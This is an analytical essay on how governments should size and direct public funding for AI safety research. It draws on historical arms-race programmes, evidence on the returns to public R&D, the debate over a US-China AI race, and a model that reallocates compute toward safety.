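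AI companies build the hazard itself as their main business, which has partial precedents. Laboratories that study dangerous viruses can release them by accident. Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that technology for pushing an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, although they feared the misuse of a defence system.

This difference gives governments choices they do not have with asteroids. They can require companies to make their AI systems safer at the companies' own expense, or they can slow the development of the most dangerous systems. Either might reduce the risk for less public money than research would. If governments do fund research, the choice of recipient matters, because university and state laboratories that do not sell AI systems have less to gain from speeding up development and less reason to play down their findings. These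 laboratories would still need access to the companies' most advanced models, which governments could make a condition of any support they give the companies.

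## Research programmes driven by great-power rivalry

A government that funds research to beat a rival usually has to guess what the rival is doing. For several large American programmes of the last century, historians now know how accurate the guess was and what the research achieved. American officials often overestimated the rival, but they also missed some threats.

### The Manhattan Project

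German chemists were the first to split the uranium atom, and by 1939 scientists who had fled to Britain and the United States feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, this fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who led the atomic research at the University of Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones were due. He had no intelligence about German work, but he assumed that German physicists knew as much as he did and might have started earlier.

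The Germans did know as much, but they decided against a crash programme at almost the same moment that the United States moved from research to production. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, gives some of the reasons. A bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and it would use materials and workers that German arms factories needed. The Germans also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed.

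By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while there were still reasons to doubt it. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November, Allied investigators captured German documents in Strasbourg. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, their scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called these documents "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. Groves was apparently not fully convinced until the following spring. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos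 once it was clear that there was no race.

Groves's rule, which was close to Dick Cheney's one percent doctrine, was to proceed as though Germany were building a bomb for as long as he could not rule it out. That was reasonable in 1942, when the two countries were in similar positions and a German bomb could have decided the war. But by 1944 hardly any evidence could satisfy the rule, because a spy who found no bomb factory may have looked in the wrong place. The project's purpose had also changed by the end of the war. It began as a defence against a German bomb, but the United States used two bombs against Japan, which had no atomic bomb.

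The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In its peak year the project took 0.4% of GDP, and the same share of GDP today would be around $124 billion.

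Very little of the Manhattan Project's spending went to research in the ordinary sense. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* attributes 84% of the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945 to the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the uranium and plutonium, and less than 8% to Los Alamos and the separate research budget combined. The project is therefore better evidence of what a government can build once scientists know roughly what to build than of what the same sum would achieve if spent entirely on research.

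The Manhattan Project produced a bomb, but it may also have brought about nuclear weapons sooner. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that they arrived perhaps a decade early, and that the Soviet Union caught up in four years only because its spies had penetrated the American project. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), better intelligence on Germany in 1942 could have reduced the need for the project and freed the money for other war production. Both claims depend on guesses about what governments would have done otherwise. The intelligence would also have been hard to get, since the British did not reach a firm view until late 1943.

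### Sputnik and the missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies soon forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of ICBMs within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the supposed Soviet lead, known as the missile gap, an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

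Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and that June, CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact, according to Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history published by the agency. There were already signs that he was bluffing. A panel of experts had expected the Soviet Union to make 30 to 40 test flights by mid-1959, but it had made only 25. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace. In February 1960 Roland Inlow, who led a group of CIA missile analysts, reported that nobody had identified a single ICBM launch site.

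The table compares two official estimates of the number of Soviet ICBM launchers with the number the Soviet Union actually had. The first estimate dates from February 1960. The second dates from September 1961 and comes from the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Date | Agencies, 1960 | Air Force, 1960 | Agencies, 1961 | Air Force, 1961 | Actual |
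|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | | | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (September) | 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | no figure | 100 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 250 | 91 |

The first forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The agencies had seen the Soviet Union test its first ICBM repeatedly and inferred that it would deploy the missile widely. They did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a less cumbersome model. British analysts made more accurate forecasts from very similar evidence, so the American error came partly from assumptions about what the Soviet Union wanted.

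In under two years, better evidence corrected most of the error in the forecasts of Soviet ICBMs. Inlow had warned that doubling or tripling the number of analysts would probably not speed up the work much, because they had so little to analyse. New intelligence, including photographs, then identified the sites where the Soviet Union was deploying missiles. The agencies' 1961 forecast for mid-1963 was about right, but the Air Force, which operated America's ICBMs, still expected nearly three times the actual number.

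It is less clear how far the estimates were to blame for the panic. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) claims that they contributed to it but did not cause it, and blames the impression that Soviet successes in space and missiles had made on officials, legislators and the public. The agency had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, since Sputnik was public knowledge and very few people had access to the estimates.

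The alarm led the United States to build missiles and, in 1958, to found NASA for civilian space research and ARPA (now DARPA) for advanced military research. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for teaching in science and languages. Federal spending on research and development reached almost 2% of GDP in 1964, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The fear was mistaken, but some of its results were very useful. ARPA, for example, went on to fund the computer network from which the internet grew.

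### The bill for the nuclear arms race

The missile gap followed a similar bomber gap. In the mid-1950s, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up its own fleet to more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviet Union had 30 of the M-4 bombers that had prompted the scare, and design flaws kept them from reaching the continental United States.

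Nobody worked out the full cost of the American nuclear arsenal until 1998, when Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* gave a total of $5,481 billion in 1996 dollars. *Nuclear Reckoning*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts this at about 29% of all American military spending over the period. Including future costs for dismantling weapons and cleaning up waste, the total is $5,821 billion.

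These figures are far larger than the amount spent on research. Schwartz (1998), in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal*, explains that 86% of the money went on missiles, bombers and other means of delivery, as well as defences and systems for targeting and control. He calls the total a minimum. It includes $1,200 billion for the nuclear share of spending on ordinary forces, which he assumes was 15% because no records show the true share. If the share was 20%, the total would be $400 billion higher.

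Fear of the Soviet Union explains only part of this spending. In 1957 the head of the US Navy thought that 720 warheads on submarines would be enough to deter a Soviet attack, but the country already had almost six times that many warheads. The armed services were also competing with one another for money. In *Atomic Audit*, Schwartz lists pork-barrel politics and secrecy among the causes, along with misrepresentation of the Soviet threat and overreaction to it.

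Officials put production ahead of everything else, addressed safety late and spent little on waste. As a result, the future bill for dismantling and clean-up is about $340 billion. Schwartz expects cleaning up the weapons factories to eventually cost about as much as making the weapons did.

### Apollo

The Soviet Union was ahead in space in 1961, having launched the first satellite and, that April, the first human. Americans feared that it would dominate space, and Congress agreed to fund the Apollo programme to land people on the Moon and bring them back.

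Apollo cost $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Like the Manhattan Project, it took 0.4% of GDP in its peak year. It achieved its goal of landing people on the Moon in July 1969 and made five more landings by the end of 1972. By then its budget had fallen as quickly as it had risen.

When Kennedy announced the goal of landing people on the Moon, the Soviet Union had no programme to do so. It approved one in 1964, in secret, so the United States had spent several years racing towards a goal its rival had not yet adopted. The giant rocket the Soviet programme needed failed on all four of its test flights between 1969 and 1972. The initial lack of a rival programme matters less here than it did for the atomic bomb, because Apollo was largely about prestige, and a Moon landing would have impressed the world whether or not anyone else was trying.

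The energy crisis of the 1970s is a useful comparison because it involved no technological race. President Jimmy Carter called the effort to overcome it the "moral equivalent of war", but federal research on energy technology peaked at only 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of Apollo's peak share. This research cost $118 billion over 35 years (in 2008 dollars), more than Apollo, and people generally regard it as less successful.

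The Congressional Research Service suggests two reasons besides the nature of the threat. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one clear goal, while energy research had to produce power that was secure, clean and affordable. The government was also the only customer for bombs and Moon rockets, whereas new energy technology had to appeal to private buyers. AI safety research resembles the energy programme in both respects, because researchers do not agree on what would count as success and companies have to adopt the results.

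### Missile defence and the Fifth Generation

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for shooting down nuclear missiles in flight. The threat was real by then, because the Soviet Union had built a very large ICBM force. Schwartz estimated in 1998 that the United States had spent about $100 billion on missile defence since the 1950s, more than half of it in the previous 15 years. Spending since Reagan's announcement averaged roughly 0.05% of GDP a year. Schwartz judged that the country was "not much closer to creating a viable missile shield".

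Supporters of the initiative say it pressured the Soviet Union to negotiate. They may be partly right, but historians disagree about how much it mattered, and any such effect would be a success for diplomacy rather than for the research. The case shows that a real threat is not enough to justify a programme if nobody knows how to build the promised technology.

Rivalry with an ally can also motivate research spending. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason. American officials feared losing their lead in computing, and in 1983 DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative. It spent about $1 billion over ten years, or about 0.002% of US GDP a year, on chips, parallel computers and military uses of AI, including a driverless vehicle. The Japanese project ended without a commercially successful machine. DARPA also failed to achieve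 the machine intelligence it had planned, though some of its work on parallel computing and speech recognition proved useful.

### Threats that officials underrated

The Soviet atomic bomb is the clearest case of the opposite error, underestimating a rival. *Are you really in a race?* mentions an American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build one. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, four years after the war.

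A better forecast could have supported more weapons research, but it could equally have persuaded Washington to offer the Soviet Union better terms while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. According to a study reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

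Warnings of a missile gap overstated the number of Soviet ICBMs, but the Soviet missile threat to America's allies was real. The September 1961 estimate that cut the ICBM count also confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. The error about ICBMs therefore did not mean that all the warnings were exaggerated.

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, but Soviet leaders wrongly assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, the Soviet Union violated the treaty itself and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments did not learn its scale until scientists began to defect in 1989.

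### Rivalry and the research budget

Governments spend more freely when they fear a rival. In February 1944, US congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for the Manhattan Project, which they knew almost nothing about. During the Korean War, the government expanded production of nuclear materials so fast that in 1953 it committed almost as much money as the whole Manhattan Project had cost. Officials knew the materials would arrive too late to affect the war. By 1964 the country had such a surplus of enriched uranium that it stopped making more.

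The evidence that governments overestimate rivals is weaker than it looks, because it comes from famous programmes. In a hypothetical example, analysts assess 100 suspected rival projects, of which 20 are real, and judge each correctly 80% of the time. They will raise the alarm about 16 of the real projects and 16 of the 80 imaginary ones. If each alarm leads to a research programme, half of the programmes will be responses to imaginary threats, even though the analysts are usually right and have no bias. Historians who study only the programmes will also miss the four real projects that did not lead to one.

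Some of the missile-gap error looks like bias, since British analysts did better with similar evidence and the US Air Force kept giving higher forecasts than the other agencies. But there are too few cases to calculate how often such alarms are false.

A sound estimate of the threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for a programme to succeed. The Manhattan Project succeeded after its original threat had disappeared, while missile defence faced a real threat and failed. The civilian benefits were sometimes large, but they do not settle whether the spending was justified, because a government could have paid for computer networks or science teaching directly, without the weapons.

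### Is China racing?

China is a much stronger rival in AI than Germany ever was in nuclear weapons. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. These figures do not cover 2026 models, and they cannot show how many months behind China is or how good each side's unreleased models are.

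Abiri concludes that advantages in AI disappear too quickly to be worth sacrificing safety for. Supporters of a race can instead conclude that the United States has no room to slow down. Either way, a gap this small leaves little of the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety.

Whether China is trying to reach AGI first is harder to establish. There is some evidence that it is:

- A national plan of 2017 aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
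- The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, have said that they are aiming for AGI or something beyond it.
- In 2025 the state set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion.
- The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that China has learned what really made the Manhattan Project work, which was talent and steady research funding.

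None of this proves that China has a crash programme. The fund equals about 0.04% of one year's Chinese GDP, a tenth of the share of US GDP spent on the Manhattan Project in its peak year, and it will pay out over several years. Local governments and state banks also support AI, so total public spending is larger, but nobody outside China knows the precise amount. A company may also aim to build AGI without the government having decided to get there first. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI, but no date for AGI.

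Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of an AI race with China may rest on misconceptions about China's priorities. It quotes Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, who describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Abiri lists several scholars who have challenged the story, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). American AI companies have found the story useful. In its advice to the government on AI policy in March 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

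A warning can be true even when the people giving it stand to gain from it. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and the Soviet Union did eventually build a large ICBM force. Still, a government has good reason to get its estimates from people who will not receive the resulting funding.

Chinese work on AI safety is also evidence about the state's aims, because a state that cared only about speed would have little reason to pay for it. In December 2024, leading Chinese developers signed voluntary safety commitments, and an official framework from September 2025 lists loss of control over AI as a risk. These documents show that Chinese officials and companies know about the danger, but not how much money or computing power they devote to reducing it. American companies have made similar promises while competing hard.

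A simple calculation shows why the answer matters so much. Suppose an American crash programme would lower the total risk by 1 percentage point if China is already racing, but raise it by half a point if China is not, because it would provoke China into starting. The programme then lowers the expected risk only if the chance that China is racing is more than one in three. (The figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of the programme, which would raise the threshold.)

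The most useful early spending may therefore be on finding out what a rival is doing, as it was in 1960. Analysts could look for signs that only a crash programme would produce, such as enormous state-built data centres, the diversion of scarce chips to one laboratory, or leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Some of this is easier than looking for missiles, because many Chinese companies release their models for anyone to download and test, and large data centres are visible from space. But intentions are as hard to judge as ever, and software leaves fewer traces than a launch site.

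In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Talks can't verify what happens inside a secret laboratory, but they could reduce the chance of a mistake like the Soviet Union's about American biological weapons. China may be overestimating the American AI programme too.

### The nuclear analogy

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons have become routine in Washington. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes in her critique of the comparison. Critics mostly object that the two technologies are too different. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, collects the main differences:

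- Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy.
- Inspectors can track uranium much more easily than software.
- States controlled nuclear technology from the start, but private companies lead in AI.
- After Hiroshima nobody doubted what the bomb could do, whereas experts still disagree about the dangers of AI.
- AI is developing quickly and in directions that are hard to predict.

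The role of companies matters most for a public budget. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies, each of whom can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people, with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She wants the government to have more time to deal with such threats. The economic historian Adam Tooze points out in a Financial Times column that the Manhattan Project was a triumph of state-run research, while the main figures in AI are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest. In 1942 no company was going to build an atomic bomb without the government, whereas AI companies are already spending heavily to build AGI.

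Others object to the nuclear analogy because of what happened after the bomb was built. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* grants that the bomb gave the United States unparalleled influence, but the arms race that followed led to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Kennedy put the chance that the crisis would escalate to nuclear war at between one in three and even.

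Hatz gives the best reply to the critics. Most of the researchers she reviewed do not assume that AI is like a bomb. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for policies that failed, or cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to show that governments can consider drastic measures. For some of these purposes, the differences between AI and nuclear weapons are helpful, because researchers can learn from why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. One of her examples is Toby Ord's study of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. He concluded that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, rivals would stay close behind, so a developer that left its safety work until the end would have very little time for it.

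This defends the study of nuclear history, but it does little to justify a large budget. Hatz herself says that copying a nuclear policy directly would require the two fields to be closely similar. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission copies one directly when it proposes a programme like the Manhattan Project. To justify the proposal by analogy, the commission would need to show that AGI has a known design that money can turn into a working system, that companies will not build it without the state, and that the rival is trying to build it first. The Manhattan Project roughly met the first two conditions but failed the third. For AGI, the second looks false, and the other two are still in dispute.

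## What public research buys

The value of a research budget depends on how much the research achieves, and most calculations so far have assumed a figure for this. Jones, for instance, assumed that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk from AI. Economists have measured how public research affects the economy. Their estimates are a useful starting point, but research that raises output does not necessarily reduce danger.

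### Civilian research

Governments tend to fund research in fields that already look promising, so any growth that follows might have happened without the money. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, tried to avoid this problem by reviewing every large change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five American agencies: NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and the departments of Defense and Energy. They kept the changes that were largely unexpected and had no obvious connection to other causes of growth, then tracked business productivity for up to 15 years after each one.

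When civilian research funding went up, productivity rose slowly, and the gain became statistically clear only after about eight years. In the main estimate, an extra dollar of research capital, meaning the stock of past research that is still useful, adds $1.71 to GDP every year. This is a return of 171%, with a 95% confidence interval from 107% to 222%. Research capital loses about 16% of its value each year, so a government has to keep spending to maintain it. With a discount rate of 7%, each dollar spent adds

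1.71 / (0.07 + 0.16) = $7.43

to GDP in present value. By comparison, the Congressional Budget Office puts the return on public infrastructure at about 12%.

One reason may be that the government funds more basic research, whose results many people can use. Basic research gets 34% of federal spending on civilian research, but only 6% of private research spending.

The 2023 abstract of *The Returns to Government R&D* put the return at 150% to 300%, while the December 2025 version puts it at 140% to 210%. The estimate depends heavily on NASA, which received most of the extra money in the episodes studied. Without NASA, the estimate is still 160%, but the interval widens to between 62% and 401%. Fieldhouse and Mertens add that these are averages for the whole postwar period and that future returns may be quite different.

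### Space and defence research

NASA's contracts look much less productive when examined by county and industry. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2023) used declassified CIA reports to list the technologies in the Soviet space programme, because NASA's own choices might have reflected which American firms were about to do well anyway. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already specialised in those technologies. NASA had to buy from these places to win the space race. Kantor and Whalley compared growth in these places and industries with growth in others from 1947 to 1992.

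In *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the work, Kantor said the favoured industries grew by 35% to 50% relative to the rest. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. Whalley put the extra output at about 30 cents per dollar of NASA spending. The 2023 working paper had put it at about $1.60, so the estimate is not very stable, but that paper also found no sign that new technology had spread to nearby firms. The abstract of the published version, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), describes the economic effects as "only modest".

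NASA research did little for local economies, even though civilian research as a whole, much of it NASA's, had large returns. One reason is that comparing places misses the gains from ideas that spread everywhere. If a new computer chip makes every county 1% more productive, the differences between counties don't change. The study also covers only manufacturing in large urban counties, and it leaves out NASA's own laboratories and the universities it funded. The Moon landing may also have produced few new ideas. Kantor thinks it mostly combined existing ones.

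Wartime research had more lasting local effects. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) traced all the inventions paid for by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of America's applied research in the Second World War. Its funding helped create clusters of high-technology firms and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. These clusters seem to have grown because inventors and firms benefit from being near each other. Some of those inventors and firms may have moved from elsewhere, so the national gain could be smaller than the gain to the clusters.

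Government-funded military research may also encourage companies to fund more research themselves. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to 5% to 6% more privately funded research in the same industry or firm. Their data covered industries in OECD countries, most of them rich, and individual French firms. To separate cause from effect, they used predicted changes in defence research, reasoning that defence budgets depend more on military needs than on an industry's prospects. The method fails if a military threat also increases an industry's private research in another way, for example because companies expect large weapons orders.

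The extra private research raised productivity. It also led foreign firms in the same industry to increase their own research. This is a drawback for a government that wants to get ahead of a rival, because part of what it pays for may help foreign competitors.

Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that American defence research raised productivity within 15 years, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Companies spent more on research after the defence research budget rose, but later cut back. Secrecy probably limits how far military discoveries spread. A larger share of defence research money than of other public research money also goes to developing and improving products, which leaves less for basic research.

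On this evidence, a government that mainly wants economic growth should prefer open civilian research. The case for a secret programme to beat a rival has to rest on its security benefits.

### From output to safety

None of these studies measured whether research reduced the risk of a catastrophe. A return of 171% could come from research that makes a technology both more useful and more dangerous. Whalley advises asking how much people value completing a mission, which for a safety programme means the value of the reduction in risk. In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Clancy warns that any one programme's results may not be typical of public research as a whole, and AI safety research is an unusual programme.

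General benefits matter because people keep them even if the feared catastrophe never comes. Research into more reliable AI might improve medical software, for instance. Suppose safety research produces only a tenth of the general benefit that Fieldhouse and Mertens found for civilian research, or about 74 cents per dollar. A $10 billion programme would then cost $2.6 billion net. In the earlier calculation with Shulman and Thornley's values, $10 billion of AI research broke even if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. With the general benefits included, a reduction of 1 in 250,000 would be enough.

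That holds only if the money is new. If the government takes the $10 billion from other civilian research, it gives up $7.43 of output for every dollar it moves. Safety research then has to make up the missing $6.69 per dollar through lower risk, which means reducing the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 10,000. This is still a modest target for people who put the risk at several per cent, but someone who puts it at 0.1% would have to expect the programme to remove a tenth of it. (Extra output and the value of lives saved are not strictly comparable, so these figures are rough.)

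### How much AI safety research there is

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for research in one week of 2026. The company spent $5.56 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the second quarter of that year. If research accounted for between half and three-quarters of that spending, and the week was typical, Anthropic was using $170 million to $250 million worth of computing power on safety each quarter.

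This quarterly figure for one company exceeds the roughly $100 million that one estimate in the first section gave for annual worldwide spending on AI's existential risk. But the two figures count different things, since much of a company's safety work deals with ordinary misuse or with faults that annoy customers. Anthropic's staff also labelled their work only on a best-effort basis.

Targets have been much higher. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. A group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Both targets cover only the resources put into research, so a company could meet them without making its systems any safer.

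The effect of the research is much harder to establish. Experimenters can show that a method removes a particular fault from a particular model or blocks a known kind of attack. To estimate how much that lowers the probability of catastrophe, they would need to know how often the fault would lead to disaster, whether the method works on more capable models and whether companies would use it. Economists could estimate the return on civilian research because they had more than 70 years of productivity data, but no such record exists for catastrophes caused by AI.

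### Limits on a sudden increase

Spending a large research budget requires enough researchers. If each one costs $500,000 a year, including computing power and support staff, a programme of $10 billion a year needs 20,000 of them. AI Impacts invited only about 18,500 people to its survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and most of them do not work on safety. The budgets in Jones's model would be harder still to spend. Lashkari, in his comments on Jones's paper, put all American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, while Jones's baseline programme would take 15.8%.

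NASA shows that an agency can grow very quickly if most of its work is engineering. Its own staff rose from 10,200 in 1960 to 34,300 in 1965, and its contractors' staff rose from 30,500 to 376,700. Universities employed less than 2% of the total. NASA could hire aircraft engineers and factory workers, but inventors in space technology were scarcer, and many of them moved to where the contracts were. AI safety also has some engineering work that could expand quickly, such as building secure test systems, but work on problems nobody yet knows how to solve depends on a much smaller group of people.

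Public money can increase the number of researchers over time. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that more civilian funding led to more doctorates in science and engineering and more working researchers. But someone who starts a doctorate today may finish after the most dangerous period, if Jones is right that it could come within ten years. AI systems that can do research themselves might relieve the shortage sooner, but they would need a great deal of computing power, and people would still have to check their results.

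Returns also fall as spending grows. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's calculation, the return is roughly the percentage by which productivity rises when research capital rises by 1%, divided by research capital as a share of GDP. Historically this was

0.11 / 0.06 = 1.8, or 180%

If research capital were ten times as large relative to GDP, the same formula would give a return of 18%, barely above the capital's 16% annual depreciation. Nobody has tried such an increase, so this extrapolates far beyond the data, but it shows why a high average return in the past is a poor argument for an enormous new programme. AI safety starts from a smaller base than civilian research as a whole, so its first few billions may earn a higher return.

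The third limit is that safety research can make AI more powerful. For example, alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers the raters prefer. The method also helped turn language models into successful commercial products. Better control makes a system more useful, so funders of safety research may speed up the development of the systems they fear.

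Safety research can also speed up dangerous capabilities, and whether that outweighs the benefit depends on the project. In Gan's model, one month of ordinary safety work reduces all later danger by about 8%. If a safety project brings every dangerous capability forward by a month, researchers lose a month of preparation, so the project has to reduce the danger by about 8% to break even. A government can limit this problem by favouring work with little commercial use, such as methods for detecting deception in AI models or protecting the models from theft.

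### Gan's model of computing power

Gan's model suggests what a larger safety effort might achieve if safety research works well. It covers the same 18 months as his model of racing companies, but includes only one company. At full speed, the company uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% to make its models more capable and 5% to make them safer.

The danger at any moment is

hazard = (danger from the current system + danger from the latest advance) × exp(−safety knowledge)

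Each month the company uses its current system adds to the danger, while an advance adds the same danger however long it takes. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H).

Gan again starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and asks how far a regulator could lower it by moving computing power from customers to safety while capability research continues at the same pace. In the main case, customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received from AI services during the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

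| Plan | Share of computing power for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| Most of the increase comes early | More than a third at first, falling to 5% by the halfway point in capability | 51% |

Customers lose the same amount under the last two plans, so the extra seven points come entirely from timing. Knowledge gained in the first month reduces the danger in every later month, but by the last month most of the danger has passed. Three-quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the second half of the increase in capability. Customers also lose less when computing power is taken from them early, because the models are weaker then and each chip does less for them.

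When the starting risk is 25%, the third plan lowers it to 14%. This is really the same result as in the first case, because Gan makes the same assumption about how well safety research works. The total hazard H falls by about half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

That assumption does not come from an experiment. The AI Futures Project judged that a cautious approach to safety would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause and chooses the productivity of safety research so that the pause has exactly that effect. The resulting figure is very favourable, since eight months of work at the ordinary 5% share would halve all later danger. Recalculating the constant plan with Gan's formulas shows how much depends on it:

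| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe with 14.8% for safety |
|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | 58% |
| Half as high | 66% |
| A tenth as high | 73% |

In each row, the risk at full speed is still 75%. With a tenfold error, customers would therefore sacrifice just as much, but the risk would barely change. The fall from 75% to 51% describes an imagined scenario and is not an estimate of what a safety budget would achieve.

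The model's case for spending early also depends on safety knowledge keeping its value. If methods developed on weak AI models fail on strong ones, the early work is partly wasted. Waiting also makes sense if better AI models make safety researchers much more productive, but their productivity would have to more than triple over the period before this could outweigh the reasons for starting early. The danger may also continue after AI surpasses human experts, although the main case assumes that it ends then. In one of Gan's variants it continues, and a plan similar to the constant one leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

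Larger efforts lower the risk by less per unit of sacrifice, partly because of the shape Gan gives to the learning formula. When most of the increase comes early, giving up the first 11.5% of customer services lowers the risk by 24 percentage points. Giving up another 23% lowers it by 15 more points, and another 35% lowers it by only 6.

Gan also considers taking the computing power from capability research. This gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research would otherwise free up. Which source requires the smaller sacrifice depends largely on how much computing power customers could use once the dangerous period ends. Anthropic's accounts show that at most 27% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. From those figures, Gan concludes that the computing power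 should come from capability research.

Neither option requires a large public budget, because a regulator could order a company to reallocate the chips it already has. The model takes total computing power as given, so it cannot show what a government would gain by buying more chips for safety researchers.

### What could be measured

A government could learn a lot about how productive safety research is before committing to a large programme. Gan lists four things that outsiders would have to measure to test the model: computing power used for research, use by customers (including idle capacity), progress in capability, and how fast particular safety work reduces the assessed danger. The last is the most important and the hardest to measure. Counting papers would not help, because a field can publish thousands without making a system safer.

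Pilot grants are a simple way to begin. Suppose reviewers judge proposals from 200 teams good enough to fund, and the government chooses 100 by lottery. Two years later, independent testers find that 45 of the funded teams have produced a safety method that works on models the team had not seen, compared with 30 of the others. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 28. Because the lottery does not favor more promising teams, it avoids the problem that Kantor and Whalley used the CIA archives to address. If the true difference were only 5 points, though, a pilot of this size would probably not detect it, and the government would need a larger pilot or a more precise measure of success.

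Prizes suit problems whose solutions are easy to recognise. A government could offer $50 million for a method that finds hidden faults in models the contestants have never examined, and it would pay only if someone succeeded. Small teams may be unable to afford the work without money in advance, so prizes work best alongside grants. The judges have to keep changing the faults, or contestants will learn to find only the kinds they expect.

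Replication would show whether early safety work keeps its value. Independent teams could repeat important experiments, first on the same models and then on each new generation. If half of the working methods failed with each generation, only an eighth would still work after three. Gan's argument for concentrating the effort early would then be much weaker.

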